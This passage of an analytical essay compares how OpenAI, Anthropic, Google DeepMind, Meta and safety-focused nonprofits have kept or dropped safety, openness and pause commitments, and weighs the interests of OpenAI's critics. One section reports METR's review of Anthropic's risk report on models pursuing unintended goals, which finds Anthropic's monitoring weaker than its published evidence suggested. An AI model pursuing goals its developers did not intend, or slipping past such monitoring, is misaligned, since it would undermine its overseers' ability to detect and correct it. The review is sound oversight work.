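Only a few of OpenAI's main critics compete with it.

| Critics | What they could gain or lose | How it affects their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors: Musk and xAI, Meta | Customers, staff and investors if OpenAI is weaker | Their unsupported testimony deserves little weight |
| Former employees with OpenAI shares | Money, if criticism lowers OpenAI's value | Criticism is more credible because it could cost them |
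| Former employees without shares | Usually little money; perhaps a grievance, a reputation or a job with a critic | Credible on what they saw, less so on colleagues' motives |
| Charities and their funders | Donations and influence; perhaps some of OpenAI's charitable assets | Reliable when they quote documents, less so on how much OpenAI owes to charity |
| Academics | Reputation, research funding and sometimes expert fees | Depends on who is paying |
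| State officials | Votes, and jobs or tax revenue in their state | Useful because they can demand private documents, but a complaint is still only one side's case |

Some people fit more than one category. Sutskever still held OpenAI shares when he gave damaging testimony about Altman, but he had also founded a competing lab, Safe Superintelligence. These two interests conflict, and his OpenAI stake is enormous, so it would be hard to dismiss him as just another rival.

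Shares can also keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI ended the practice after Daniel Kokotajlo exposed it. So the silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

OpenAI's lawyers overlooked a more plausible conflict of interest among the charities. The petition asked Bonta to distribute OpenAI's charitable assets to organisations "fully independent of OpenAI". Some of the petitioners were grant-making foundations and nonprofits, which might have received or managed part of that money. But the OpenAI Foundation now makes grants too, so other charities have a financial reason not to criticise it.

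A past donation from a rival is also weak evidence of bias. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, yet the institute later publicised xAI's loss of public-benefit status. The Next Web notes that Bonta, one of the state officials, had declined to join Musk's suit. Bonta sued OpenAI six months after Musk lost, over conduct unrelated to Musk's donations.

### Which claims depend on an interested witness

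The next table separates claims readers can check in a document from those that still rest mainly on the word of someone with a stake in the answer.

| Claim | Main evidence | Does it depend on an interested witness? |
|---|---|---|
| The charity's certificate forbids private gain | State filing | No |
| OpenAI's founders expected to become less open | Sutskever's 2016 email | No, though OpenAI first published it with a cut |
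| OpenAI removed its investors' profit caps | OpenAI's own announcement | No |
| Musk sought control of a for-profit OpenAI | His 2017 emails and a company registration | No |
| xAI gave up public-benefit status | Nevada records | No |
| OpenAI demanded nonprofits' papers on matters beyond Musk | The subpoenas | No |
| Musk made his early gifts on condition that OpenAI stay open and nonprofit | Musk's testimony; his September 2017 email supports the nonprofit part for later gifts | Largely |
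| Musk discovered how far OpenAI had moved from its nonprofit mission only when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion | Musk's testimony, which his own posts contradict | Yes |
| Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and spoke of his children controlling AGI | OpenAI's account of private conversations | Yes |
| Competitors were behind the nonprofit critics | OpenAI's suspicion | Yes, and the groups deny it |
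| OpenAI meant its subpoenas to intimidate | The groups' inference from how broad the demands were | Partly, and OpenAI denies it |

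## Have other developers kept to their safety or openness commitments?

OpenAI's rivals face similar pressures under different legal structures, so their records help show how much the structure matters. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have each dropped or weakened a prominent commitment. In 2026 Anthropic kept another commitment and lost a government contract as a result. The developers that still publish everything are far behind the leading companies.

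### How Anthropic's trust works

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. It never promised to publish its models' weights, so keeping Claude closed did not break a commitment. Its main commitments concern safety, and it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help the board keep them when they conflict with profit.

Anthropic designed the trust for "key junctures", when it expects the board's decisions to have consequences far beyond the company. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust owns one Class T share, which gives it no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's share-offering papers give the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy.

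Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop company decisions, but this may overstate its powers. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a pseudonymous writer who studied the certificate of incorporation, found only a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. If the trustees objected to such an action, they would have to rely on their directors to prevent it.

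Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says they must first notify the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. The notice gives management a chance to object before an appointment, but not a veto.

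By November 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them as:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

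Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four is known mainly for that. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the offering papers in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The safety researcher Paul Christiano was a trustee until 2024, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

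Research on foundation-owned companies suggests that they do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* questions whether trustees on one-year terms will think that way. It also describes the trust's enforcement rules as odd, because shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company but presumably wouldn't sue trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

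The trust has been slow to use its main power, electing directors. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. So for more than four months the trust could have chosen a majority of the board but had not done so.

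### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic's lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders against the trustees. The required majority grows over time, so the trust should become harder to change as Anthropic's models become more powerful. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but warned that enough investors acting together could end the trust's role.

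Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for three years, so outsiders couldn't check the details. It filed the agreement with its offering papers on 26 October 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The same papers introduced a new source of control, a single Class F share that Anthropic's seven founders hold jointly. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%. The founders can therefore choose the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect. If they can't reach a majority among themselves, their share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. It lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google hold shares without general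 voting rights.

This should make it harder for outside investors to attack the trust, since they can no longer win a general vote without the founders. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they join a rival.

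The trust is therefore a weaker check on the founders than its four board seats suggest. *Amoral Drift* warned that staff with a large stake in profits could pull a company away from its mission, and Anthropic has now given its staff some formal power as well. But employees could also use that power to defend safety, and they would probably know about a problem before the trustees did.

The founders also have a great deal of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, the day the share sale closed. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. They would keep their joint voting majority after these donations, and two charities have already given Dario Amodei the right to vote their Anthropic shares.

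Anthropic put another 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The commitment to charity is large, but the fund's shares carry no voting rights, so it can't use them to restrain the company.

### What became of the promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Suppose a new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and Anthropic's security was too weak to stop criminals from stealing it. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to fix its security before training anything stronger, whatever its competitors were doing.

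Anthropic then revised the policy several times. In October 2024 it adopted more flexible thresholds but kept a duty to pause if it couldn't protect a dangerous model. That change is easy to defend, because Anthropic had written the original rules before anyone knew much about testing for dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for models at the level of Claude Opus 4, which no longer covered theft by some sophisticated insiders. This change is harder to defend because Anthropic made it shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.

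In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while its competitors pressed ahead.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which reviewers called a "moving goalpost". The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying the companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

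Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, and no public evidence shows that the promise was about to trigger a pause. Kaplan's reasoning also fits the race between two labs described earlier, in which even a lab with no interest in money may rush if it distrusts its rival. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The promise was valuable because it applied regardless of what they did, and Anthropic dropped it when competition became intense.

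In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Their proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither company defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic took the same position in its offering papers. It would let in outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

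A long pause would now be very expensive for Anthropic. Zinner reports that the company has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. It will owe that money whether or not it trains new models. But it expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale, enough to cover those twelve months with no revenue. Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of several months, though it would have more trouble recovering the lead it lost.

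### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic now relies more on publishing its risk assessments and letting outsiders examine them, and the Future of Life Institute gives it credit for promising third-party audits. On 20 October 2026, METR, the evaluation organisation that Joe Benton joined after leaving Anthropic, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend.

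METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good values. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

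The review is partly to Anthropic's credit, since METR drew on unpublished material and was free to publish an embarrassing conclusion. But it also exposes a weakness in the policy. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, each stronger model needs a new safety argument, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 less than three weeks after METR published its review. METR also can't make Anthropic stop, whereas the original policy at least specified what the company should do when its safeguards were inadequate.

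### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic did keep two other commitments under pressure. Its contract with the US Defense Department, worth about $200 million, barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic remove those limits. Anthropic refused and lost the contract.

The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked the designation, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 27 August the court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investors' guide.

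The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, equal to about 0.6% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Lévesque cites for the first nine months of 2026. The designation was much more dangerous, because it could have driven away other customers who sell to the government. Anthropic couldn't know that it would win in court, and it could have avoided the dispute by deleting two clauses.

The refusal may have impressed customers and helped Anthropic recruit researchers who wouldn't have worked on autonomous weapons, so a cynic could say it was good for business. But a company that cared only about profit would probably not have risked a fight with its own government for those benefits.

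The two limits were also narrow. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Claude, and added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. If he is right, Claude can contribute to such a disaster without Anthropic breaking its promise.

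It makes sense that Anthropic kept these limits and dropped the pause. A contract clause specifies what the customer may not do, so Anthropic could easily tell that the government wanted to do something prohibited. To decide whether safeguards have "fallen behind", the company has to judge itself. Refusing one customer also costs a fairly predictable amount of money, whereas Anthropic could lose its position in the race by pausing.

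### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their mission when they sold the London laboratory to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported in 2024, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Google never announced who sat on the board, so outsiders could not know whether it had ever objected to anything.

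The founders then sought more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years asking for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it depended on Alphabet, Google's parent company, for money. DeepMind's 2019 accounts show that Alphabet had waived a debt of £1.1 billion.

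In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal power over the company but could not use it in practice. DeepMind's founders had neither legal nor practical power over theirs, because they sold their shares to Google before asking for control, and Google then had little reason to agree.

In June 2018, after employees protested against a project to analyse military drone footage, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, defended the new principles in a joint post. They cited global competition over AI and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development".

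That is a serious argument, and many people with no financial interest in defence contracts agree with it. But it doesn't explain why Google had to remove the whole list, including the part about surveillance, when it could have permitted specific kinds of defence work and kept the rest. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, which leaves it to judge each project for itself.

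The 2014 promise seems to have eroded more gradually. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to TIME. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and relaxed their rules between 2024 and 2026. The institute couldn't establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release that executives want.

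Google DeepMind has kept some of its safety commitments and extended others. Its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, now covers manipulation, misalignment and models that only Google's staff use. But Google DeepMind too has weakened its commitments on pausing.

### Meta and the business case for openness

Meta's best-known commitment was to openness. In July 2024, when Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would spread power more widely and would be safer because more people could examine them. He also wrote that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model, and that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so giving Llama away cost Meta little revenue.

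A year later, Zuckerberg wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta then moved its leading work to closed models. By December 2026, the best American open-weight model came from Amazon.

The change doesn't prove that Zuckerberg was insincere in 2024. He had always left room to withhold a model that became too dangerous, and models had become much more capable. But his business argument better explains the change. Openness suited Meta's business while the company was trying to catch up and wanted outside developers to build on its technology, but much less so once it was spending tens of billions of dollars a year and hoped to have a leading model of its own.

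This resembles Altman's 2022 proposal to publish a model before Stability AI did. A company that is behind can release open weights as a cheap way to attract developers and push down its rivals' prices. The same reasoning could apply to the Chinese companies that now publish the best open-weight models, and they might also close their models if they took the lead.

However, Meta can't undo its earlier releases, because anyone who downloaded the Llama weights can still run them. Publishing weights is unusual among the commitments in this dispute because the public keeps the benefit even if the company no longer has a reason to provide it.

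### Nonprofits and safety-first developers

Several organisations have tried to avoid commercial pressure altogether. Ai2 has the best record on openness, which it extended with Olmicro in November 2026. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2 project to build open models for science. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but less than Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers, which average about $194 million a day.

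EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3. In February 2022 it published GPT-NeoX-20B, then among the largest language models with public weights, though it had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. It became a nonprofit institute in 2023, with support from companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face. It concentrated on research that needs openness rather than trying to keep up with the largest models. In 2025 it and its partners released eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, along with two models of seven billion parameters trained on it. That work showed that developers can train a useful model without secret or unlicensed data, but it didn't bring EleutherAI closer to matching the most advanced models.

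LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It wants to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could check the behavior of other developers' agents. This plan doesn't require LawZero to outcompete other developers, so its small budget is less of a handicap than it would be for a developer of general-purpose models. LawZero is also too new to have faced much temptation to drift from its mission.

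Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is the most interesting case because it was well funded. It is a for-profit company that promised to work on a single product, a safe superintelligence, and said this would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Within a year it had raised about $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Investors were evidently willing to back a company that planned to sell nothing for years, which weakens the claim that they always demand products.

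By late 2025 Safe Superintelligence had released no model, so outsiders couldn't tell how capable or safe its systems were. Sutskever said in an interview that November that he might change the plan, partly because people may need to see powerful AI in use before they can understand it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for iterative deployment. He may well be right, but a gradual release would expose his company to the customers and competitors it was designed to avoid.

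None of these four organisations has publicly tested its founding promises by building a frontier model. Ai2 and EleutherAI have kept theirs while building far smaller models, LawZero isn't trying to build the most capable system, and Safe Superintelligence had shown nothing that outsiders could compare. Their records show that an organisation can resist commercial pressure when it doesn't need much capital.

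### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies more broadly. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a survey, and five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in each area. The institute published the averages but kept the individual grades confidential.

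| Developer | Legal structure | Overall score (4.0 is an A) | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 (C+) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a for-profit company | 2.01 (C) | C- | D |
| Meta | For-profit company | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | 0.88 (D-) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a for-profit company | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F |
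| xAI | For-profit company | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | 0.47 (F) | F | F |
| Mistral | For-profit company | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The two developers with unusual structures came first and second, but this is weak evidence that structure helps. Scores among the ordinary for-profit developers range from 0.33 to 2.01, a much wider gap than the one between Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Something other than legal form must explain most of that variation, perhaps the founders' beliefs or the regulators each company answers to. Using the ranking to judge structure is also partly circular, because "company structure and mandate" is one of the 37 indicators.

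The institute campaigns for restraint in AI development, so it isn't a neutral judge. Two of its indicators reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the previous year. Reviewers could also weigh the evidence as they liked. The grades are still of some use, especially as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did badly on existential safety regardless of their structure. But given these limitations, the difference between 2.28 and 2.01 shouldn't carry much weight.

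The timing matters more for OpenAI, because the reviewers saw no evidence from after 3 June and the grades therefore don't reflect the Hugging Face incident in July or the pause in August. The index also mainly grades current practices, so a company that kept modest promises could score lower than one that broke an ambitious promise. The finding about pause pledges is more useful here than the grades, because readers can check it against the companies' successive policies.

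### Does every structure yield to financial interest?

In her November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Lévesque compares the legal structures and conduct of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and considers how the law might hold them to their missions. She concludes that all three "move to the beat of the market", putting financial interest first whenever it conflicts with their missions. She argues that this is because frontier AI needs so much capital that every developer must keep investors willing to pay, whatever its certificate of incorporation says.

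The next table puts the main cases from the other developers side by side.

| Developer | Promise | Pressure | What changed | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Competitors' progress | Dropped the promise to pause alone (2026) | Published risk reports and outside reviews |
| Anthropic | No autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance | Demand from the Defense Department | Lost the contract | Both limits |
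| Google DeepMind | No military use; an ethics board (2014) | Google's ownership | Failed to win independence (2021); relaxed its limits on military use | Little that outsiders can verify |
| Google | No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance (2018) | Competition and defence demand | Deleted the list (2025) | General promises on oversight and human rights |
| Meta | Open models (2024) | Cost and ambition at the frontier | Closed its leading models | Weights it had already published |
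| Ai2 | Full openness | Shortage of money | Nothing major | Weights, data and code, far from the frontier |

Most of these cases support Lévesque. Google has no special structure and Anthropic has an elaborate one, but each withdrew a prominent promise and cited competition as a reason. Anthropic's trust doesn't appear to have prevented the change to the scaling policy, and nobody outside the company knows whether the trustees tried to stop it.

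But "any" tension is too strong, because Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms is a clear exception. Its handling of Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws for as little as $50 a run, is probably another. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale and released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. Holding Mythos back also protected Anthropic from lawsuits and bad publicity, so it is a weaker exception than refusing the Defense Department's terms. OpenAI's pause in August is a third possible exception, but it is weaker for the same reason.

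Comparing Google with Anthropic on weapons gives some reason to think that corporate structure matters. Google deleted its weapons pledge in 2025 without any public threat from the government. Anthropic kept two narrower limits a year later, while the government was punishing it. But the convictions of Anthropic's founders could explain this just as well as its trust could, and there is no public evidence that the trust's directors made the decision.

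Lévesque's explanation also can't rest on the need for capital alone. Safe Superintelligence raised billions while selling nothing, and Google was already one of the world's richest companies when it dropped its weapons pledge. Competition explains those changes better than a shortage of money. A nonprofit at the frontier would help separate the two explanations, since it would face the same rivals without having shareholders, but none exists.
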